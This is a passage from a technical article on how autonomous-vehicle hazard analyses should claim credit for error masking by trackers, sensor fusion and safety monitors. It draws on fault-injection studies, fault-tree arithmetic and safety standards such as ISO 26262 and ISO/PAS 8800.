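where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance. An error is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. To avoid simulating every error, DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable in the driving system affects the others. The researchers trained it on runs with and without errors, and it predicts the car's state one step after each possible error.

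Each of three Apollo scenarios had 2,400 frames and 41 possible errors, which makes 98,400 combinations. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days per scenario. The search picked out 561 critical errors in less than four hours. Simulating those took another 54 hours and confirmed 460 of them as hazards.

Guided search found hazards much faster than random testing, but part of the difference comes from what the researchers injected. The 460 hazards are about one in 640 of all combinations in the three scenarios, so 5,000 random draws from the same list should have found about eight. The random experiments found none, probably because they included other kinds of error, such as bit flips, and a different driving system.

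Jha and colleagues attribute the masking to frequent new sensor data, tracking, Kalman filtering in the fusion stage, and a controller that smooths the commands. They did not switch any of these off, so their results don't show how much of the masking came from filtering or fusion.

There is some indirect evidence of masking. DriveAV, which has a separate network that detects free road, coped better than Apollo when the researchers removed obstacles. The guided search also never selected the camera's object class for corruption, but 15 per cent of its critical errors corrupted the class after fusion. This fits the idea that fusion corrects camera errors, although the search used the model's predictions to select what to corrupt.

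Removing a pedestrian was critical around the moment Apollo first registered them, when the tracker has little or no history from which to predict their position. Another 42 per cent of the critical errors affected the throttle or the input to the controller, where neither tracking nor fusion can mask them.

Newer tools also search for where an error inside a network does the most damage. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) does this for Openpilot's driving model in 60-second simulations, choosing which bits to flip and when.

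### Errors inserted between perception and control

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, inserted errors into the object list just before it reached the controller. Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five other cars. They ran the scene 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with the injection module on. The errors entered after perception, so no tracker or fusion stage could mask them. Only the controller's choice of gap could make them harmless.

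The published odds imply that about 1.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision without injection and 3.9 per cent with it. The next table compares the odds of a collision for each type of error with the odds without injection.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Rotated view | 2.5 times |
| Phantom car | 2.2 times |
| Delayed data | 1.8 times |
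| Wrong distance | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

These results depended heavily on the details of the situation. A rotation of 25 degrees to the right raised the odds about sevenfold, while rotations to the left had no significant effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

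The experiment also directly tested how an error's persistence affects collisions. In one setting, the software randomly selected on every cycle, about every 15 milliseconds, whether to inject the error. In the other, it selected once at the start and kept that selection for the whole run. With the same probabilities, both settings produce the same average share of wrong cycles, but the odds of a collision rose 2.3 times with intermittent errors and 3.9 times with permanent ones. A tracker would probably widen this difference, since it could bridge many of the short errors.

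Even the higher figure understates the danger of a lasting error. The probability of injecting an error ranged from 1 to 50 per cent and averaged 18, so about four in five of the "permanent" runs contained no injected error. If those runs crashed at the normal rate, the runs with an injected error crashed roughly a fifth of the time.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on another result. In the permanent setting, the smallest distance to another car fell by an average of 1.73 metres, from 8.62 metres. If only 18 per cent of runs contained an error, the distance in those runs would need to have fallen by an average of 9.5 metres, which is impossible because it exceeds the starting distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps a side effect of the injection module. Golden runs should therefore include the injector, switched on but inserting nothing.

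### Damaged sensors in Apollo

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested the whole chain from damaged sensor data to driving. Their tool, FADE, imitates 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. They tried each fault in 100 simulated scenes with Apollo and repeated the experiment ten times. They counted a violation only if the car drove the same scene properly without the fault.

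| Fault | Violations per 100 scenes |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera turned or moved | 0.6 for each |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| Overexposed camera image | 28.1 |
| Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Missing lidar beams | 60.8 |
| Lidar moved | 90.6 |
| Lidar turned | 95.0 |

Apollo's fusion masked the errors from a misaligned camera almost completely, but errors from a misaligned lidar got through in nearly every scene. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on the lidar for distance, so the lidar can correct the camera's positions but the camera can't correct the lidar's.

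Lidar cannot mask camera errors in every task. A reddish tint in the camera image made Apollo read green traffic lights as red, and a yellowish tint made it drive through yellow lights. Lidar does not measure colour, so it could not correct these errors.

These counts are not hazard rates for the road, because a genetic search adjusted each fault to make it as harmful as possible, and violations included blocking another road user or failing to reach the destination. The severity settings may also differ between tests. Rain on both sensors caused 38.7 violations, fewer than the 85.8 for rain, snow or dirt on the lidar alone, although a fault on both sensors should be at least as harmful as its effect on one.

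The researchers repeated some of the violations with a real car and cardboard obstacles. On average, 60 to 92 per cent occurred again, depending on the fault. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic for those faults. However, they repeated only cases that had failed in simulation, and did not check whether the real car also failed where the simulated one had not.

In the DriveFI and FADE experiments, the systems mostly masked brief misclassifications and slight camera faults. They failed to mask heavy damage to the camera image, most lidar faults, and the removal of a pedestrian at a critical moment.

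### Two ways a test overstates masking

Injecting isolated errors is the easiest way to overestimate how well a system masks errors. Tests with one-frame gaps don't show whether the system can mask a 20-frame gap, however many are run. Deleting frames at random is only slightly better, because real misses cluster.

A better test takes real gaps in detection, each a run of one or more missed frames, from labelled video and copies them into the simulation. Suppose that out of 1,000 real gaps, 900 last one frame, 90 last five and 10 last 20, and that in the chosen scene the car copes with all but the 20-frame gaps. The masking rate is then 99 per cent. A test with only one-frame gaps would have given 100 per cent, because it would have left out the 10 dangerous gaps.

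The second mistake is to inject errors into one channel when real causes affect several. Suppose fusion masks 99.9 per cent of errors in a single channel but only 20 per cent of those that affect both, and that 5 per cent of real errors affect both. The share that gets through is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 4.1%

That is 41 times the 0.1 per cent a single-channel test would find. In Openpilot, Rubaiyat and colleagues found no hazards when they corrupted only the camera's distance, but found hazards in 27 per cent of cases when they also corrupted the radar's. They attribute the hazards mainly to the radar errors, so a camera-only test would have given almost no evidence about redundancy.

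FADE includes some causes that affect more than one sensor, such as strong light that overexposes the camera and disturbs the lidar. Tian and colleagues found that this greatly increased violations, because neither sensor could make up for what the other had lost. An analyst can build similar tests by choosing a cause, such as low sun or a knock to the roof rack, and injecting all its effects at once.

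### What 1,000 runs without a hazard prove

If each run has a probability q of ending in a hazard, the probability of no hazard in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit with 95 per cent confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 1,000 runs without a hazard, the limit on the hazard rate is about 0.3 per cent. To show a rate below one in 100,000, the analyst would need about 300,000 runs. An Apollo simulation takes nine minutes according to Jha and colleagues, so these runs would take one computer about five years.

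The limit applies only to the set of errors and scenes the analyst sampled from. DriveFI's 5,000 random experiments produced no hazards, which would give a limit of 0.06 per cent, but its guided search confirmed hazards in at least 0.16 per cent of its own list. Both figures can be correct because they describe different sets of errors. The runs must also be independent, so 1,000 repeats of one scene in a deterministic simulator count as one run.

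By contrast, the hazards confirmed by a guided search show that dangerous errors exist, but they don't show how likely an error on the road is to cause a hazard. The 82 per cent figure is the share of the search's predictions that came true.

### Recording masked errors on the road

Injection tests need realistic errors, which cars in use can supply if they record the errors they mask. Crash and braking records are no substitute because they leave out masked errors. If a software update raises a detector's miss rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the tracker may hide almost all of the extra misses, but nine misses in a row become 512 times as likely, even if misses are independent.

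Driver alerts did not reliably indicate hazards in the guided Openpilot tests. The system gave no alert for 402 of the 1,316 hazards, while 656 other errors triggered an alert but no hazard. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that monitoring track both how often perception fails and how long each failure lasts.

Coasting gives a direct record of both. Each time a track continues without a detection, the car can log:

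- when the gap began and how many frames it lasted
- the object's class, distance and speed
- whether the detector found the object again, the object left the sensors' view or the tracker deleted the track
- whether the planner would have acted differently without that track

The last item shows which gaps mattered. Engineers can obtain it by rerunning the planner on the saved data with the coasting track removed.

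The car should log every disagreement between redundant channels, including which channel reported the object, which answer the system used and how long the conflict lasted. If the system has a guardian or a vote, the car should also log rejected answers and outvoted models. Saving a few seconds of raw sensor data from before each event lets engineers work out later which channel was right.

Neither record captures an error that all channels share from the start. Engineers can find some of these errors by working backwards from later detections. If the car first detects a parked lorry at 20 metres on a straight, open road, the lorry was almost certainly there at 60 metres as well, so the earlier frames count as joint misses. Engineers need an outside reference, such as a second vehicle or a roadside sensor, to find an object that no channel ever detects or a bias that affects every channel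 equally.

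## Claiming credit for masking in a hazard analysis

An analyst can claim credit for masking in four ways. In a failure modes table, the analyst may write that an error has no effect and give it a low severity. In a fault tree, the analyst may put two channels under an AND gate, which multiplies their failure probabilities. A requirement may allow a detector to miss some frames. Finally, a manufacturer may develop each of two redundant parts to a lower integrity level, which means a less strict process than a single part would need. Each claim needs a lot of evidence, even though it takes only a few words to make.

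### One row of a failure modes table

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues analysed an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a learned detector to find its dock. They adapted HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which experts combine guide words such as "no" or "more" with each function of a system to find what could go wrong. One row of their table covers a brief loss of camera data, which could send the vehicle on an erratic path, and lists "Acoustic guidance system" as the mitigation.

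A reviewer could not tell from the entry on the acoustic system whether that system is already running when the camera data stop, how quickly it takes over or how accurately it locates the dock. The short entry is understandable, because the published table is only a partial illustration. The same column also lists a camera health monitor, which detects a fault, and keeping a safe distance when uncertain, which is degradation. Only the acoustic system could mask the loss of camera data, but the column does not distinguish it from the other entries.

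The next table shows the same problem for the stopped car from the earlier sections. The eight-frame limit follows from a tracker that drops a car after nine missed frames in a row. The version numbers and test results are invented.

| Column | Bare entry | Complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Object detector | Object detector 4.2 with tracker 2.0 |
| Failure mode | Misses stopped car | Misses a stopped car in the lane ahead, at up to 40 km/h and ten frames a second |
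| Effect on the vehicle | None, masked by tracker | None if the gap lasts up to eight frames (0.8 seconds) |
| Precondition | | The tracker confirmed the stopped car before the gap; daylight, dry road |
| Evidence | | Labelled video of 3,000 different stopped cars; the recorded gaps replayed in closed-loop simulation |
| Residual effect | | Longer gap, or no track when braking should start: late braking or none. Seen in 9 of 3,000 approaches, so at most 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence |
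| Severity | Low | High (collision at up to 40 km/h) |
| Action | None | Add a second channel; repeat the tests after any change to the detector or tracker |

Masking makes a collision less likely but does not reduce its severity. An analyst who wants to assign a low severity to short gaps should put them in a separate row and leave the long gaps in a row marked "high".

The complete entry also leads to a different decision from the bare entry, which would have ended the analysis here. If the car approaches a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, as Salay and colleagues assumed, a rate of 0.5 per cent means an unmasked miss about every 100 kilometres. Many of these misses would not end in a crash, but the tracker alone is clearly not enough.

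### A fault tree with two channels

Suppose the car gets a radar channel as well as its camera channel, and the software accepts a report from either. Each channel misses the stopped car on one approach in 10,000. The fault tree, written from the top down, looks like this:

- The planner gets no report of the stopped car in time. Either of the next two events is enough to cause this (an OR gate).
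  - Both channels miss the car for separate reasons. This needs both of the following (an AND gate):
    - the camera channel misses the car (10⁻⁴)
    - the radar channel misses the car (10⁻⁴)
  - A common cause makes both channels miss the car (5 × 10⁻⁶).

The AND gate gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one approach in 100 million. An analyst who left out the common cause would stop there. With an error correlation of 0.05, the two-channel formula gives

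0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁸ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

This is one approach in 200,000, about 500 times the first figure, and the common cause accounts for 99.8 per cent of it. Making the camera's own faults ten times rarer would reduce the AND gate's probability to 10⁻⁹ but would hardly change the total.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the analyst has to justify the event it produces. The analyst can do this by listing the conditions that could affect both channels and estimating each separately. The numbers in this example are invented too.

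| Shared cause | Share of approaches | Chance that both channels miss the car | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy rain with spray | 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A knock that misaligns both sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A type of vehicle that neither channel's training data contained | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each figure needs its own source. Weather records can show how often the rain occurs, test-track runs how often both channels fail in it, and repair records how often sensors move. The total is still a lower limit, because it covers only the causes somebody thought of. The analyst should add an allowance for the rest and state that this allowance is a judgement.

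Direct testing can also check the joint miss rate. About 600,000 approaches without a joint miss would support a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per approach with 95 per cent confidence. At one approach every 500 metres, that is 300,000 kilometres of representative driving, which a test fleet can drive. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁸ with the same confidence would take 150 million kilometres.

### When two sensors do not make an AND gate

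The gate must match what the software does with the two reports. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. SMIRK has a radar and a camera, but neither is a backup for the other.

When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, the software passes the latest camera image to a learned detector, which checks for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and results that break simple rules, such as a pedestrian detected in midair. The car brakes only if all these checks pass.

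A missed pedestrian belongs under an OR gate, because an error in any one stage can stop the car from braking. If the radar missed 1 per cent of pedestrians, the detector missed 7 per cent and the safety cage wrongly rejected 1 per cent, SMIRK would miss about 9 per cent, more than any stage alone. Needless braking for a traffic cone belongs under an AND gate, because the detector has to mistake the cone for a person and the safety cage has to accept the mistake. The hazard analysis can therefore claim credit for masking false detections, but not for masking misses.

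Borg and colleagues made this choice because they judged that a driver can usually respond to a missed pedestrian by braking, but cannot counteract needless braking. They therefore credit the driver as a later safeguard, and that credit would not apply to a driverless car with the same software.

### How tolerated misses become requirements

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building a safety case for a learned component. It advises that redundancy from components that are not learned may reduce the assurance burden on the learned component, and that the learned component's requirements should reflect this. The advice could apply to a conventional tracker, but it does not cover a second neural network.

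In AMLAS, the safety case for the component explicitly assumes that the requirements it was given are correct. The argument that they are correct belongs in the safety case for the whole vehicle. A detector team can therefore prove that its detector finds pedestrians in 80 per cent of frames even if nobody has shown that 80 per cent is enough.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, wrote a requirement of this kind for a car whose camera takes 30 images a second. Under it, the detector should miss an object in at most one in five frames. They explain that the car's limited computing power may prevent the detector from finding everything in every frame, and that the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame.

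That explanation covers one missed frame at a time. The requirement may allow much more, depending on how a tester reads it.

| Reading of "one in five" | Longest gap it allows |
|---|---|
| At most one miss in any five consecutive frames | 1 frame (0.03 seconds) |
| At most one miss in each separate block of five | 2 frames (0.07 seconds) |
| At most 20 per cent of the frames in a ten-second video | 60 frames (2 seconds) |

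Only the first reading fits the stated reason for the credit.

The detection distance in a requirement also needs checking, because it determines how much time the car has to spare. Gauerhof and colleagues require detection at 50 metres because they say a car at 60 km/h needs about that far to stop comfortably when slowing by 20 km/h every second. But at that rate the car stops in three seconds and 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The extra 25 metres leave 1.5 seconds for late detections, provided that braking that hard is acceptable. At the gentler rate in the stopped-car example, the car would need 69 metres to stop.

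Borg and colleagues adapted the requirement for SMIRK. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. This wording is clearer, but SMIRK processes only ten images a second, so a single miss lasts three times as long. SMIRK also has no processing stage that carries a camera detection over to the next image, so nothing masks the miss. If a permitted miss falls on the first image that should trigger braking, braking starts a tenth of a second late, and a car at 70 km/h travels 1.9 metres in that time.

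Another SMIRK requirement limits missed detections to 7 per cent within 50 metres. If misses were independent, a detector at that limit would miss a pedestrian at least twice in 4.2 per cent of five-image sequences, over four times the share the sequence requirement permits. To comply, it would have to miss fewer than about 3.3 per cent of pedestrians. A team that tested only the overall miss rate could easily overlook that the detector did not comply. Borg and colleagues classify the sequence requirement as unrelated to their data requirements, although the training data strongly influence which pedestrians a detector misses repeatedly.

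Some of these figures appear in more than one document, but the repetition is not independent support for them. Borg and colleagues took an accuracy target of 93 per cent from an example in AMLAS, then checked it in their own tests. The one-in-five rule came from Gauerhof and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote AMLAS.

### From missed stop signs to a score for single images

Hawkins (2025) gives a newer example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British Standards Institution. The analysis starts with how many stop signs the whole vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Because the car gets many frames of each sign, the detector can miss the sign in some of them without the car missing it altogether. Allowing for this and for braking distance, Hawkins derives a requirement to detect stop signs in 95 per cent of the frames in which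 one is within 80 metres.

This is a sensible order of work, but a share of frames, like recall, does not distinguish brief misses from signs the detector never recognises. The requirement also needs limits measured by sign, such as the longest permitted run of misses for any sign and the share of signs the detector may miss completely.

Hawkins then converts this requirement, and those for false detections and position errors, into a minimum mAP of 0.90. mAP combines several kinds of error in single images, so it does not measure consecutive misses. He notes that developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements.

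The limit on false detections depends even more on later stages. It appears to allow a false stop sign on up to 1 per cent of frames, which at ten frames a second is an average of one every ten seconds. Hawkins mentions that a car could compare a detection with its satellite position, but an analyst would have to show how many false signs this removes.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest testing any such requirement by simulating a system that meets it. An analyst can replace the real detector with an artificial one that makes the worst errors the requirement permits. Under the loosest reading of "one in five", the artificial detector would lose a pedestrian for two seconds just before the car should brake. If the car hits the pedestrian, the requirement is too weak, even if the real detector performs better.

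### What the standards ask for

| Text | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions of electronics and software in road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards in road vehicles without a malfunction |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products |
| ARP4761A | 2023 | Safety assessment of civil aircraft |
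| EASA concept paper on machine learning | Second issue, 2024 | Guidance for learned components in aviation |

Standards bodies revise these texts, so a claim should name the edition that it relies on.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard without counting the safety mechanisms inside the system, so a tracker cannot lower the rating. The rating determines an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may then use decomposition to split a level D requirement between two parts, for example at level B each. Each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and an analysis of dependent failures must show that the parts are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same software are normally not independent enough.

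These conditions rule out many designs with learned components. In SMIRK, neither the radar nor the camera can make the car brake for a pedestrian on its own, so the braking requirement cannot be split between them. The lidar monitor that Buerkle and colleagues tested does not check an object's class, so it could not take over a requirement about classes. A lower integrity level lets engineers develop a part less strictly, but it does not raise the number of pedestrians a detector may miss.

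A detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes may be working as its developers built it. Borg and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 covers such hazards. Analysts look for the conditions that trigger the error, decide whether the system's response is acceptable, and then test known scenarios and search for unknown ones. Masking can be part of an acceptable response, but the evidence for it has to be collected under the triggering condition, such as dark clothes at night, rather than averaged over all driving.

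ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to addressing masking directly. According to Hawkins, it requires developers to define measures, which may be architectural, to reduce the risk from AI component errors, and to argue that those measures are effective. If the AI meets its requirements for only some inputs, developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole system. They must also confirm that the safety requirements hold after integration. A hazard analysis entry that reads only "masked by tracker" would not meet any of these requirements.

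UL 4600 applies the same principle to a complete autonomous product. According to the National Academies, the standard requires evidence and logical reasoning to support every safety claim.

In aviation, analysts who follow ARP4761A use common mode analysis to check that the events under an AND gate are independent in the aircraft as built. The two-channel tree needs this check, but the process is much older than learned perception and was not designed around training data. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, asks applicants to cover the particular risks of machine learning in their safety assessment. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have drafted a joint process for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324.

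According to both the car and aviation texts, a claim of redundancy needs evidence of independence. An engineer still has to find out how large the correlation is.

### Errors a reviewer should look for

The easiest mistake is to count the same tracker twice. Suppose a detector has a dangerous gap on 1 per cent of approaches, and the tracker bridges 99 per cent of these gaps. The camera channel then fails on one approach in 10,000. Suppose the supplier provides the 1-in-10,000 figure and the analyst doesn't know that it already includes the tracker. If the analyst multiplies it by another 1 per cent, the result is one in a million. If the analyst does this for both channels, the AND gate gives 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁸.

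Double counting can also happen across documents. A team may relax the detector's requirement because a tracker follows the detector, and an analyst may later credit the tracker again for masking the extra misses this allows. Reviewers should check whether each rate was measured before or after tracking. If both channels share one tracker, the tracker's failure should appear once in the fault tree, as a common cause.

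Credit for coasting also requires an established track. Suppose 2 per cent of dangerous situations begin with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and the detector misses such pedestrians as often as any others. Then tracking can reduce dangerous misses by a factor of 50 at most. The analyst should put objects that appear suddenly in a separate branch of the fault tree and claim no credit for the tracker there.

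Average rates can hide the conditions in which masking fails. In this invented example, a tenth of driving is at night:

| | Day | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First channel misses | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% |
| Second channel misses | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Both miss, if independent within each condition | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0017 per cent, a sixth of the true average. For someone crossing the road at night, the risk is almost 60 times the claimed figure. An analyst should calculate credit separately for each condition, and the manufacturer may have to restrict the car to daytime. SMIRK's safety case applies only to clear daytime weather on rural roads, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

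Two channels with separate sensors and computers can still be trained on the same data. The SMIRK project trained and tested its detector with eight human figures from a simulator's catalogue. Borg and colleagues used different figures for training and final testing, but all of them are upright, because SMIRK is not designed to detect people who are sitting or lying on the road. A second detector trained on the same catalogue would probably also be poor at detecting people in those positions, and a test with the same catalogue would not reveal it.

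Labels cause a similar problem if the same people, following the same instructions, mark the images for both channels. The channels could also inherit the same weaknesses if both were trained from the same existing network. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, the developers save a lot of training by starting from a network that an autonomous truck used earlier. A reviewer should therefore ask where each channel's data, labels and starting weights came from.

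### When retraining changes what a safeguard catches

Manufacturers retrain learned components often, and the credit for a safeguard may not carry over even if the safeguard has not changed. A monitor that stopped 75 per cent of crashes last year may not stop 75 per cent of the fewer crashes that the improved software would otherwise cause this year.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this in the CARLA simulator. A single learned network drove the car. A separate monitor that did not use machine learning detected obstacles with lidar and could apply the emergency brakes. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 test scenarios, with four levels of traffic.

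They first let each version drive without the monitor and recorded any crash. They then replayed the drive with the monitor allowed to brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The share of crashes that it prevented is its coverage. The crash rate with the monitor is

crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

The next table compares the second and fifth versions of the network. The monitor was the same throughout.

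| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic: crashes per km without monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Light traffic: coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Light traffic: crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km without monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles: coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km with monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

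With twice as many vehicles, retraining made the network alone crash 26 per cent less often, but the car with its monitor crashed 18 per cent more often. It also crashed more often at all the other traffic levels, four in total. An analyst who combined the new network's crash rate with the monitor's old coverage would have underestimated the car's average crash rate by 39 per cent.

The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent. Suppose an old version causes 100 dangerous situations, of which the monitor can resolve 80. If retraining removes 70 of those 80, coverage falls from 80 to 33 per cent, but the number of crashes stays at 20. A drop in coverage alone therefore doesn't show that the car has become more dangerous. That happens only if retraining also adds situations that the monitor can't resolve, as it must have done in the simulations.

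The experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it happens. The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues trained the network only once. They also set up the test so that the monitor could not cause crashes by braking needlessly. They say their figures do not apply to real vehicles, but that anyone making a safety argument cannot assume such surprises are rare.

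The same can happen to a detector and its tracker. If retraining removes thousands of one-frame misses but adds a few two-second gaps, the detector's miss rate falls but the car becomes less safe. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to reassess the whole system whenever its learned part changes. This is why the complete table row includes version numbers for the component and calls for new tests in its last entry.

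### Partial credit or none

The case for allowing some credit is that learned perception, as the National Academies put it, will never be perfect. An analyst who ignored masking would have to treat every missed frame as a potential crash, even though a car that loses a tracked vehicle for a tenth of a second usually behaves as before. Developers would spend their effort on the most common misses instead of the longest ones. Allowing no credit would also give a car with radar the same calculated risk as one without it, which would remove a reason to fit radar. Even with a correlation of 0.05, the second channel in the fault tree makes a missed car 20 times rarer.

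The case against claiming credit is that the evidence is expensive and quickly goes out of date. The evidence applies only to one combination of software versions in the conditions that engineers tested, and a manufacturer may release new software every few weeks. Masking also protects people even if nobody claims credit for it, and a team that uses the credit to justify a weaker detector loses margin that might have covered an unforeseen error. A reviewer can confirm in minutes that a team has claimed no credit, but may need months to examine a claimed correlation of 0.05.

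The argument against credit is strongest for redundant channels, where a small unmeasured correlation changes the result by a factor of hundreds. It is weaker for short gaps in an established track, because engineers can measure how long those gaps last and replay them in simulation, and the tracker's limit is a known setting. A reasonable policy is to allow credit for such gaps up to a tested length, and to limit credit for a second channel to what joint tests and an analysis of common causes can support.

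It also helps to show how much of the safety claim depends on the credit. For the two-channel car, the analyst can present three results:

| Treatment of the second channel | Approaches on which the planner gets no report |
|---|---|
| No credit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Credit limited by a common cause | 1 in 200,000 |
| Full credit, assuming independence | 1 in 100 million |

If the target is one in 100,000, the car meets it only with credit for the radar, so the reviewer knows to concentrate on the common-cause event. If the manufacturer retrains the camera's detector without repeating the joint tests, the figure the evidence supports goes back to one in 10,000, provided the radar channel has not changed.
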